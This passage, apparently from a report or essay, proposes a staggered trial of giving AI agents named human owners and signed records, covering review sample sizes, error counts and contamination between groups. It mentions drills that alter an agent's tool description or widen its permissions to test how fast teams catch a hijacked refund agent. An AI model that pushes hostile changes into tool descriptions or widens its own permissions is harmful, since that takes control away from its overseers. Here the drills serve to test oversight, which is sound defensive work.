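| 5 | Owner and record | Owner and record | Owner | Owner |
| 6 | Owner and record | Owner and record | Owner and record | Owner |
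| 7 | Owner and record | Owner and record | Owner and record | Owner and record |

Because the order is random, the groups should be similar at the start. A better model or a busy Christmas would affect all four groups, so researchers could compare teams within the same quarter. Adding the signed record after the named owner would show whether signing improves on ownership alone. Every team would eventually get both, which should make managers more willing to take part.

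To measure ordinary errors, reviewers who don't know which group a team is in would check 200 random decisions per team each quarter. If owners reduced the error rate from 2% to 1.5%, detecting the change would take about 11,000 decisions per condition, and somewhat more because decisions within a team resemble each other. This design provides at least 16,000 per condition. At five minutes each, the 56,000 reviews would take about 4,700 hours, or two to three people working full-time for a year.

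The reviewers should count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments, since an owner could reduce one by increasing the other. They should also record the hours owners spend, so the organisation can judge whether another control would have been a better use of that time.

Serious attacks would still be too rare to count, because even if 8% of teams had one each year, 40 teams would have only five or six in the whole study. Researchers could instead run unannounced drills, changing a tool's description or widening a permission on a safe copy of the agent, then timing how long the team took to notice and stop it. If a hijacker could take £10,000 an hour through the refund agent, stopping an attack three hours sooner would save up to £30,000.

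The groups wouldn't stay completely separate, because an owner in group 1 might fix a shared MCP server that group 4 also uses. That would make ownership look less useful than it is. Putting teams that share tools in the same group would reduce this problem. Teams might also behave better because researchers are watching, though that should affect all the groups.

Few companies have 40 suitable teams, but a bank, a large government department or a group of retailers could run such a study. They would have to start before ownership became compulsory everywhere, because a rule that every agent must have an owner by a single date would leave no agents without owners for comparison. With England's named-GP rule, researchers could at least compare patients above and below an age cutoff.
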